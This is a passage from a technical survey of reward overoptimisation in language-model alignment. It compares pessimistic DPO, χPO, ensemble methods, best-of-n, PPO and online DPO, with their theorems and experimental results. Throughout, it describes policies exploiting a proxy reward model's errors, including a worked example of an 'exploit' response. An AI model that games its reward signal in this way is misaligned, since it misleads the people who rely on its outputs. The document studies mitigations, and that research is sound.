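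The researchers tested pessimistic DPO in only two settings. In the length-bias experiment, it had no advantage over distillation. In a problem with three responses, its solution hardly changed when they added a comparison of the best response with the worst, which the other two comparisons already implied. Under IPO, adding the same comparison shrinks the range of scores by a third.

### Imitating the preferred responses

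Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a max-min problem that needs no list of reward models. They look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a chosen baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the ordinary reward-model loss on the comparisons. The minimum selects a reward model that makes the policy look bad next to the baseline. Contradicting the comparisons raises $\mathcal{L}(r)$, but lowering the reward of an unseen response costs nothing there, so a policy gains little by favouring such responses.

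To turn this into a training loss, Liu and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward model, the best policy is the exponential reweighting from which DPO starts. Expressing the reward through that policy cancels the normalising term and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big]$$

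The added term is the standard loss of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. If the baseline is the reference policy, this is pessimistic DPO with $\gamma = \eta\beta$, apart from a constant. Liu and colleagues instead used the preferred responses as the baseline in their experiments. The loss then affects unseen responses indirectly, because raising the probability of the preferred responses leaves less for the rest. In the four-response example, W would end up with all the probability, leaving none for U and V whether they are good or bad.

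The theorem for the max-min problem bounds the learned policy's shortfall from a comparison policy by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{C^2 + 1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

plus a smaller term for the comparison policy's KL divergence. $N$ is the number of comparisons. $C$ is a variant of single-policy coverage that asks how well accuracy on the data carries over to the comparison policy and the baseline. The theorem requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the class of reward models contains the true reward.

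Extending the guarantee to the training loss requires a further condition. For any two reward models in the class, there must be a third that does at least as well in the minimisation as their average, whatever the policy. A convex class satisfies this because it contains every average of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class, and Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the combined loss can fail to achieve a single-policy guarantee, a criticism they also apply to Fisch and colleagues' version.

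Liu and colleagues tested the loss by retraining two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. They report that it made the preferred responses' probability fall less and that it beat DPO on held-out prompts and two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. These results support using the loss in practice, but they can't show whether it works for the reason the theorem gives, since imitating good answers could help by itself.

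### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues change the regulariser instead. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, the same divergence that InferenceTimePessimism uses for selecting among samples. Let $z = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, and χPO replaces it with

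$$\beta\,\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

χPO also clips the reward difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, but leaves the rest of the DPO loss unchanged. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy.

The new term makes the loss depend on absolute probabilities, whereas DPO's loss does not change if W and L both become ten times less likely. In the four-response example, before clipping, the χPO loss is much lower for policy 1, which keeps W likely, than for policy 2 (0.0002 against 0.0096). Clipping weakens this effect, because a policy that makes L rare enough reaches the lowest possible loss even if W has a probability of only 1%.

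The theorem therefore also assumes that, under every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt, including unseen ones, differ by at most $V$. At least one response has a factor $z$ of 1 or less, so no response has a factor above $1 + V/\beta$. With $V = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this limit is 6, compared with about 148 for DPO's exponential weights. In a trained network, however, clipping applies only to the training pairs and does not enforce the limit elsewhere.

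The bound on the policy's shortfall from any comparison policy has the same form as the one for InferenceTimePessimism, but $\varepsilon^2$ now stands for the error from having only $n$ comparisons:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. If $\beta$ suits the comparison policy, whose coverage is $C$, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. Choosing $\beta$ without knowing $C$ gives $C/\sqrt{n}$.

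The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference policy generated the training responses. The class does not have to be convex. The bound is more useful as a guide to scaling than for calculating a value, because the factor $e^{4R}$ alone is about 160,000 if rewards range from 0 to 3.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task. They also constructed a small problem in which DPO cannot match χPO at any value of $\beta$, because DPO either overoptimises or stays too close to the reference policy.

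### An ensemble of DPO policies

The training responses often do not come from the reference policy. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains answers from many language models, including GPT-4, and developers cannot look up the probabilities that a proprietary model assigned to its answers. In such cases, χPO measures coverage with the wrong distribution. It treats a response as risky if the reference policy rarely produces it, even if the response is common in the data.

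Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several DPO policies. They split the comparisons into $L$ separate parts of equal size and train one policy, $\pi^\ell$, on each. A small positive margin $\lambda$ inside the sigmoid makes every policy infer a smaller reward difference from the same verdicts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\ell(x,y_w) - \hat r_\ell(x,y_l) + \lambda\big)\big]$$

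In the theory, $\lambda$ depends on how often the data repeat a comparison. If a response wins 8 of 10 comparisons with another, the margin lowers the estimated difference from 1.39 to 0.69, as if the response had won 8 of 12. If it wins 80 of 100, the margin lowers the difference only from 1.39 to 1.29.

PEPO then takes the minimum of the policies' implicit rewards, much as worst-case aggregation takes the minimum of reward scores. The implicit rewards first need a common zero point. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so if a policy moves a lot of probability to one response, its implicit rewards for all the other responses fall. Without a common zero point, the minimum for those responses would come from that policy alone.

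PEPO therefore centres each policy's implicit rewards within the prompt. It subtracts $\beta\zeta^\ell(x)$, where $\zeta^\ell(x)$ is the average of $\log(\pi^\ell/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses to that prompt in the other parts of the data. Using the other parts presumably avoids averaging over the responses that trained the policy. The combined reward is

$$r^-(x,y) = \beta\,\min_\ell\left(\log\frac{\pi^\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \zeta^\ell(x)\right)$$

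The best policy for this reward under the usual KL penalty is again an exponential reweighting of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference probabilities and $\beta$ cancel, which leaves

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \propto \min_\ell\ \pi^\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}$$

The following example has two policies and three responses. Responses A and B occur in the data, but J does not. For simplicity, both policies use A and B for centring.

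| | A | B | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| DPO policy 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| DPO policy 2 | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| Minimum without centring, rescaled | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Minimum with centring, rescaled | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Policy 2 has moved most of its probability to J. Without centring, its low probabilities for A and B determine the result for both, and B scores higher than A although policy 1 strongly favours A. With centring, A scores highest, and J falls slightly below its reference probability because policy 1 does not favour it as policy 2 does.

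### Generating a response

Computing $\pi_{\text{out}}$ directly is infeasible because rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. They draw a response from one of the DPO policies and accept it with a probability that depends on how far the minimum lies below that policy's value. They argue that any of the policies can supply the draws because the minimum never exceeds that policy's value. With centring, $e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}$ can be larger than 1, so the acceptance probability must be divided by that factor to stay valid. In the example, 61% of draws from policy 1 would be accepted.

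Strong disagreement makes acceptance rare. The researchers suggest that a model could decline to answer when too many draws fail.

For most of their large tests, they used a faster rule that takes the minimum one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$\pi_{\text{token}}(y_h\mid x, y_{<h}) \propto \min_\ell\ \pi^\ell(y_h\mid x, y_{<h})$$

This token-level rule has no centring term. Barla and colleagues argue that it is even more pessimistic than the rule for whole responses, but rescaling after every token can remove the caution. Suppose two policies each start with "Yes" or "No" equally often and agree on what follows "Yes". After "No", one policy gives two possible continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other reverses them. Ignoring centring, the minimum over whole responses gives "No" a probability of 17%. The token-level rule leaves it at 50%, because the disagreement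 after "No" cannot affect the choice of the first word.

### What the theorem requires

PEPO's theorem covers a finite table of prompts and responses, with no generalisation between entries. If $|X|$ is the number of prompts, $|A|$ the number of responses and $R$ the largest reward, the shortfall from a comparison policy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where the shortfall includes the KL penalty. $C$ is single-policy coverage under the actual data distribution, and the developer needs to know neither $C$ nor that distribution. A second bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ when $\beta$ is large and the data cover every response of the comparison policy well.

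The theorem requires $\tfrac72\log(|X||A|^2/\delta)$ ensemble members, rounded up. For one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, 32 members are enough. For answers of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the requirement is more than 70,000, and the factor $|A|^2$ makes the bound meaningless.

The published proof also has gaps. It sets the reward difference for each pair of responses separately, but the differences under a single policy must be consistent with each other. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons, no policy can reproduce all three results. For a pair that never occurs in the data, the proof uses an estimated difference of minus infinity, although the training loss leaves this difference arbitrary, as stated in the same proof.

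This second gap concerns the responses missing from the data. If each response had its own parameter and all the policies started from the reference, training would leave an unseen response's parameter unchanged in every policy. The policies would then differ little on that response, so taking their minimum would not single it out for a penalty. PEPO's caution about unseen responses therefore depends on networks generalising differently from different comparisons. In the bag-of-words model, policies trained on similar comparisons would all favour "good good", and so would their minimum.

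### Tests of the ensemble

Barla and colleagues first tested PEPO on small problems where they knew the best response. With 20 possible responses, PEPO found the best one in all five runs at every ensemble size they tried. An ensemble of three members worked best, far fewer than the 32 in the theorem.

They then returned to the example in which the best response makes up 93% of the data. PEPO and χPO both beat DPO when the reference policy matched the data. When the reference policy instead gave the best response a probability of only 0.025%, χPO failed because it treated that response as highly uncertain, but PEPO still found it with enough data.

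The language-model tests used UltraFeedback and four models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. The members shared a frozen network and differed only in small LoRA additions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared the trained models' answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates at each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO, token-level | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
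|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the differences are larger than the sampling error over prompts. But all runs used one random seed. The supervised loss also trained the model to imitate both preferred and rejected answers, whereas Liu and colleagues used only the preferred ones, so the last column is not a fair test of their method.

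DPO's win rate fell after the first few epochs, while that of PEPO with two or three members levelled off. Some of this stability may come from less training. Every run used batches of 64, so each member of a three-member ensemble took a third as many steps per epoch as DPO. The paper also doesn't compare the minimum with the mean of the same policies, although in best-of-n, taking the mean gave most of an ensemble's benefit.

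These tests do not follow the theorem closely. They used two to four members, a constant $\lambda$ of 0.1 and mostly the token-level rule, with the most likely token chosen at every step. The exact minimum rule took about 80 hours to evaluate on one GPU, against 1.25 hours for the token-level rule, because its acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued. The researchers therefore replaced the minimum with the mean probability minus 0.1 standard deviations when they compared rejection sampling with the token-level rule. This variant had the highest win rates, but with three members the theory would require subtracting about 1.4 standard deviations.

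## Do best-of-n, DPO and online reinforcement learning overoptimise differently?

With all three methods, answers can improve at first and then get worse as optimisation continues. The methods differ in how far they can move the output away from the original policy's and in what causes the decline. Best-of-n picks from a limited number of responses generated by the policy. PPO keeps updating the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, while DPO's results depend on how a network generalises from a fixed set of comparisons.

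### What limits each method

Best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as likely, because a response with probability $p$ appears among $n$ draws with probability at most $np$. This holds for any scoring rule, including an ensemble's minimum. This bound also limits the KL divergence to $\log n$, since that divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection changes a response's probability.

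The exact value is slightly lower. Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given one. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

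Gao and colleagues treat this formula as exact, but when responses can tie, it is only an upper bound. For example, a policy that always writes the same answer has a KL divergence of zero for every $n$.

PPO has no such cap. It limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, but not how far the policy moves from where it started, so small changes multiply. A response whose probability rises by 20% in each of 50 rounds ends up about 9,100 times as likely. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In best-of-n, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence.

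PPO can also reach responses that the starting policy would practically never write. If an overrated response has a probability of one in a trillion, best-of-12,500 returns it at most once in 80 million attempts. PPO can reach that response in stages, as long as each stage scores better than the last.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, observed this movement during training. They trained a network to predict which tokens were plausible continuations in the reward model's training data, then separated PPO's responses by whether they contained any implausible tokens. The share that did grew as training went on, and the proxy reward model ranked these responses less accurately. The researchers tested this by pairing PPO's responses with the starting policy's answers and checking whether the proxy and gold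 models scored the same one higher. In three runs, they did so for 72–76% of pairs with plausible responses, but only 58–62% of pairs with implausible ones, which is little better than chance.

Dai and colleagues conclude that reward overoptimisation, as they define it, does not arise in DPO, which has no separate reward model. They attribute DPO's decline in performance to overfitting the training pairs. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since DPO's implicit reward can also be wrong about responses missing from the data. With either problem, further training makes the answers worse.

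### The curves for best-of-n and PPO

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes with the distance from the starting policy, which they define as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gain over the starting policy fits a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The positive constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and between reward models. In both formulas, $a$ sets the initial gains and $b$ determines how quickly overoptimisation cancels them.

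The best-of-n curve has slope $a - 2bd$, so it peaks at

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

The reinforcement learning curve has slope $a - b\log d - b$, so it peaks at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

To compare the shapes, we can divide distance by its value at the peak, giving $x = d/d^*$. The constants then cancel, and the gain as a fraction of its maximum is $2x - x^2$ for best-of-n and $x(1 - \log x)$ for reinforcement learning.

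| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-n: share of highest gain | Reinforcement learning: share of highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, while reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its gain. Few people would take best-of-n that far, because if the peak is at 6 nats, reaching it takes about 1,100 candidates and reaching 24 nats takes about 70 billion. The steep decline in the table is therefore mostly an extrapolation, whereas a PPO run can continue past its peak if it is left running.

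Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found that it still fitted. Their reinforcement learning formula is flawed near the start, where its slope is infinite, and they do not expect it to hold there. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted and extrapolated worse.

Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size, so only $b$ had to change. The peak of the reinforcement learning curve can be very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. For example, if $a/b$ is 3, lowering $b$ by 10% nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak for reinforcement learning, but raises it by only 23% for best-of-n.

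### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

The gold reward rose and then fell at far higher KL divergences with PPO than with best-of-n. A best-of-n policy and a PPO policy, both at a KL divergence of 6 nats, are therefore not equally optimised.

One reason is that the KL divergence counts every change, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose the starting policy begins one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and PPO drifts until every answer begins that way. This alone adds 6.9 nats, more than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000, even if the answers are no better or worse. Best-of-n changes the policy only by ranking complete responses, so less of its KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

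The KL divergence is also an average, which can hide a huge increase in the probability of one response. Suppose training raises a nonsensical response from one in a billion to 5% and scales down all other responses evenly. The KL divergence is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{10^{-9}} + 0.95\log 0.95 \approx 0.84$$

Best-of-5 has about the same KL divergence, but it would return the nonsense at most five times in a billion. Two policies can therefore have the same KL divergence and very different exposure to a reward model's rare, large errors.

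Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-n and PPO at equal proxy reward, which both directly optimise, and the two looked much more alike. PPO at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Much of the difference between the fitted curves therefore comes from how much KL divergence each method uses to gain the same proxy reward.

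Even within reinforcement learning, KL divergence is a reliable guide to overoptimisation only when the method stays the same. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but no higher gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Dai and colleagues' method, described below, kept improving at KL divergences where PPO with a KL penalty had already started to decline.

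### Overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* repeats this kind of measurement for methods that learn directly from preference pairs. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used three losses, which differ in how they treat the implicit reward difference $m$ between the preferred and the rejected response:

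| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect once $m$ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Keeps pushing $m$ up, ever more weakly |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Pulls $m$ back down to 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Stops pushing |

They tried seven values of the coefficient $\beta$ for each loss and model size. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference. Each run lasted one pass through the data, and they also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints. They used the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset in place of a gold reward.

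Under all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. With a small $\beta$, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the pass and got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. There were too few checkpoints to locate the peak more precisely. Stopping these runs before the policy had seen all the comparisons would have given better summaries.

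Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences under the same settings and started to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model overoptimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

IPO was generally less prone to overoptimisation than DPO and SLiC, which performed similarly. DPO's loss keeps rewarding larger differences without limit, while SLiC's stops once a pair's difference reaches 1. SLiC still overoptimised about as much as DPO, so such a limit may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. IPO also corrects differences that have become too large, which could explain its advantage.

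The researchers fitted the reinforcement learning formula, $d(a - b\log d)$, to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$, the same general shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The fits therefore show that DPO rises and falls like the other methods, but not which of them it resembles more. The constants are also not comparable with those from Gao and colleagues' experiments, because a win rate cannot exceed 100% and their gold reward has no such limit.

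DPO's usual training statistics did not reveal the peak. The implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC, and a weak relation for IPO only because larger models did better on both. The loss was no more useful. A fall in the probability of the preferred responses was not a clear warning either, because win rates at first improved as it fell.

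Length explains only part of the decline. Correcting for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. In a small artificial problem with only one comparison, all three losses moved probability to sequences missing from the data, as the previous section described for DPO.

### How much caution PPO needs

Coste and colleagues compare conservative scoring under two methods most closely, because they used the same ensembles for best-of-n and PPO. In best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation on their own. In PPO, both reduced overoptimisation and gave better final results than the mean or a single reward model, but the gold reward still declined after peaking.

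When combined with either conservative score, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to stop the decline without noticeably lowering final performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, stopping the decline took a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. At a KL divergence of 100 nats, the smaller weight subtracts 1 point from the objective and the larger subtracts 20. Conservative scoring therefore replaced most, but not all, of the KL penalty.

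With noisy labels, the minimum and the variance penalty always matched or exceeded the average final performance of a single reward model across the range of KL penalties the paper tested. Their advantage was largest when the KL penalty was small. This would be expected if the ensemble and the KL penalty address the same errors, since a strong KL penalty keeps the policy from reaching many of the responses that an ensemble would penalise.

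The experiment shows that best-of-n and PPO needed different protection over the ranges in which the researchers ran them. It does not show how the methods would compare at equal proxy reward, or that best-of-n is inherently safer at the same level of optimisation. Best-of-12,500 has a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, while many PPO runs went much further, and the plots cut them off at 150. The researchers also calculated KL divergence differently for each method, using the formula for best-of-n and a separate estimate for PPO.

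Dai and colleagues tested PPO with larger models. Their starting policy was the instruction-following model Alpaca-7B. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled the data for proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion. They tried ensembles of four reward models, using either the minimum score or the variance penalty. They report that most of the baseline methods, including ensembles, still overoptimised, and suggest that all the ensemble members overrated some unfamiliar responses. Answers grew almost to the maximum length with both ordinary PPO and the variance penalty, but stayed shorter with the minimum.

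Their own method, BSPO (behaviour-supported policy optimisation), penalises implausible tokens rather than measuring disagreement. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward a partial response will eventually receive. BSPO sets this prediction to a very low value after any token that is implausible given the reward model's training data. In the main experiments, this meant any token with a predicted probability below 0.0001. Responses made of plausible tokens keep their ordinary value, whereas an ensemble penalty can also lower the score of familiar responses. BSPO still cannot catch a bad response made entirely of plausible tokens if the reward model overrates it.

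In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The table gives win rates against the starting policy.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with an ensemble's minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose throughout all three runs. Ordinary PPO ended worse than its starting policy, while taking the ensemble's minimum kept most of a small gain. Two checkpoints per run are too few to locate a peak, but the results agree with Coste and colleagues' finding that conservative scoring slows the decline in PPO without always stopping it.

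### DPO against PPO

Dai and colleagues also compared these online methods with DPO and with RPO, Liu and colleagues' version of DPO that adds training to imitate good responses. The table shows the win rates of DPO and RPO against three other policies.

| Method | Against the starting policy | Against PPO | Against BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| RPO | 70.6% | 66.6% | 29.7% |

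Both offline methods beat PPO but lost clearly to BSPO. Dai and colleagues say that PPO did poorly because it overoptimised severely, and that the offline methods lost to BSPO because they cannot try new responses.

This comparison does not show that DPO generally overoptimises less than PPO. The paper's standard PPO baseline lacked the KL penalty that developers normally use to limit overoptimisation, while DPO includes the coefficient $\beta$ by design. PPO also learned preferences through a proxy reward model, unlike DPO. The section that reports these win rates does not name the judge, and a judge trained on similar data could favour some methods.

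The table does show that adding a safeguard can change the ranking. Online reinforcement learning ranked below DPO when it had no safeguard and above DPO when it had one. Someone who compared only PPO and DPO might have blamed online training itself for the poor result.

### Fresh responses or a different loss?

PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss and their data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate these factors in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by running DPO on responses from older or newer versions of the policy. In offline DPO, the starting policy writes all the responses before training begins. In online DPO, the current policy writes new responses at every step. In semi-online DPO, the model that writes the responses is updated to match the current policy only every few steps.

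They compared these versions with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an online algorithm related to PPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, uses their average reward as a baseline, and moves the policy towards responses that score above it and away from those that score below.

The researchers trained separate models for mathematics problems and ordinary user requests, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the mathematics problems, a program checked the final answer. On the user requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO learned from pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The offline and online methods therefore had the same source of reward within each task.

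The first column of results is accuracy on mathematics problems. The other two are scores on chat requests, which GPT-4o judged, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. The paper labels some of the chat columns inconsistently, so the labels here follow its table on combining the two tasks.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
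| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Online DPO did much better than offline DPO, which uses the same loss, and performed similarly to GRPO, which uses a different one. On these tasks, fresh responses mattered more than the choice between the two losses. On mathematics, updating the model that generates responses only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, practically the same as fully online DPO, but on user requests the researchers found that interval too unstable.

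Fresh responses help because they include the policy's current mistakes. If training makes a strange response more likely, that response can appear in the next round and get a low score from the reward model. In offline DPO, the data never include it. Online correction works only if the reward model scores the mistake low. If it overrates the response, online training makes the response even more common.

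Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training with the reward model, because the model tended to score longer responses higher. They therefore chose the checkpoint with the highest reward after correcting for length. As a result, the table's results for user requests come from before any serious decline that this check could detect. They show that online training reached a higher quality than offline DPO, but not how quickly each method gets worse as training continues.

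Online DPO with the reward model on user requests alone also reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss that the chat scores do not measure. Training on user requests and mathematics together gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. The fall may come from forgetting as well as overoptimisation, since the reward model was not meant to preserve mathematical ability.

### How far to optimise with a given number of comparisons

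A larger preference dataset should allow more optimisation before the reward model becomes unreliable. Aouad and colleagues derive how much more in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the learner has $M$ comparisons. For a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain over the reference policy is at most

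$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit the learner because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about any other responses. At best, the learner can choose the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, so the earlier bound on the expected maximum applies, scaled by $\sigma$.

The limit that $K$ places on the gain follows from a general inequality between expected values and the KL divergence. For normally distributed rewards and any positive $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

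The best budget $K$ therefore grows like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one cannot raise the bound. With $p = 0.01$, for example, the two limits meet at 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and at 8.7 nats for 300,000. In best-of-n, these budgets correspond to about 34 and 16,000 candidates. Once the dataset is large, doubling the number of comparisons allows about twice as many candidates, but only about 0.7 nats more KL divergence.

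The fraction $p$ describes how far comparisons generalise from one prompt to another, and it cannot be read directly from a dataset. The formula is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget after collecting more data than for choosing the first one. Using the same number of nats for PPO would also be risky, because the bound does not account for the KL divergence that PPO uses on changes unrelated to reward.

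The theory explains why gains level off, but not why the gold reward falls. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the bound by using a proxy that equals the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. With this proxy, a policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so optimising the proxy can never lower the gold reward on average, and pessimism would not improve the expected result. The decline in real experiments must come from learned reward models that fall short of this ideal.

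In the experiments, peak reward grew with the square root of $\log M$, as the formula predicts. The researchers did not separately fit the best KL budget, so its growth with $\log(pM)$ remains a theoretical prediction. Besides best-of-n, they tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Instead of training a new policy, they sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighted them exponentially by proxy reward. With the smallest proxy and no label noise, the square-root formula explained 99% of the variation in peak reward for both methods.

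This agreement provides little evidence about how PPO behaves beyond the starting policy's usual responses. Reweighting cannot add a response to the pool of 8,192 or make any of them more than 8,192 times as likely, so it has much the same kind of cap as best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

### A missing comparison

None of these experiments uses the same ensemble for best-of-n, PPO and DPO. Coste and colleagues used the same ensemble for best-of-n and PPO, but not for DPO. Dai and colleagues used ensembles only in PPO, and trained their DPO policies on preference labels without an ensemble. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model for DPO and GRPO, but did not use an ensemble or best-of-n.

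Comparing results across the papers cannot fill this gap. Coste and colleagues' main reward models had 44 million parameters, while Lanchantin and colleagues' had 8 billion. The tasks range from short summaries to mathematics, and the outcome is a gold reward in some experiments and a win rate in others. The researchers also tuned the methods differently, and a low $\beta$ in DPO or a missing KL penalty in PPO can cause a decline that a better setting would have avoided.

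A fair experiment would start all three methods from the same policy and use the same ensemble to score candidates for best-of-n, provide the reward for PPO and label pairs for DPO. Offline DPO and DPO with fresh responses would need separate runs, because the age of the data makes a large difference. Each method would have to continue past the point where its gold reward peaks, with the gold reward reported against both the ensemble's score and the KL divergence. Repeating the runs with the ensemble's mean as well as its minimum would show how much of any protection comes from the minimum's caution rather than from averaging.

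## How much caution is enough when the true reward is unseen?

Every cautious method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the penalty weight $\lambda$, the number of candidates $n$ or the coefficient $\beta$. Researchers usually pick the value that gives the highest gold reward or the most correct answers. A developer has no gold reward, and the reward model's score can't replace it, because that score keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. But developers can often obtain a small trusted sample of responses judged by people, an answer-checking program or a much stronger model.

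### Too little caution and too much

Suppose an ensemble of reward models scores three responses to a prompt. One is ordinary, one is better, and one exploits an error in some of the models. The last three columns give the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

| | Mean | Variance | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
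| Better response | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Exploit | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −8.00 |

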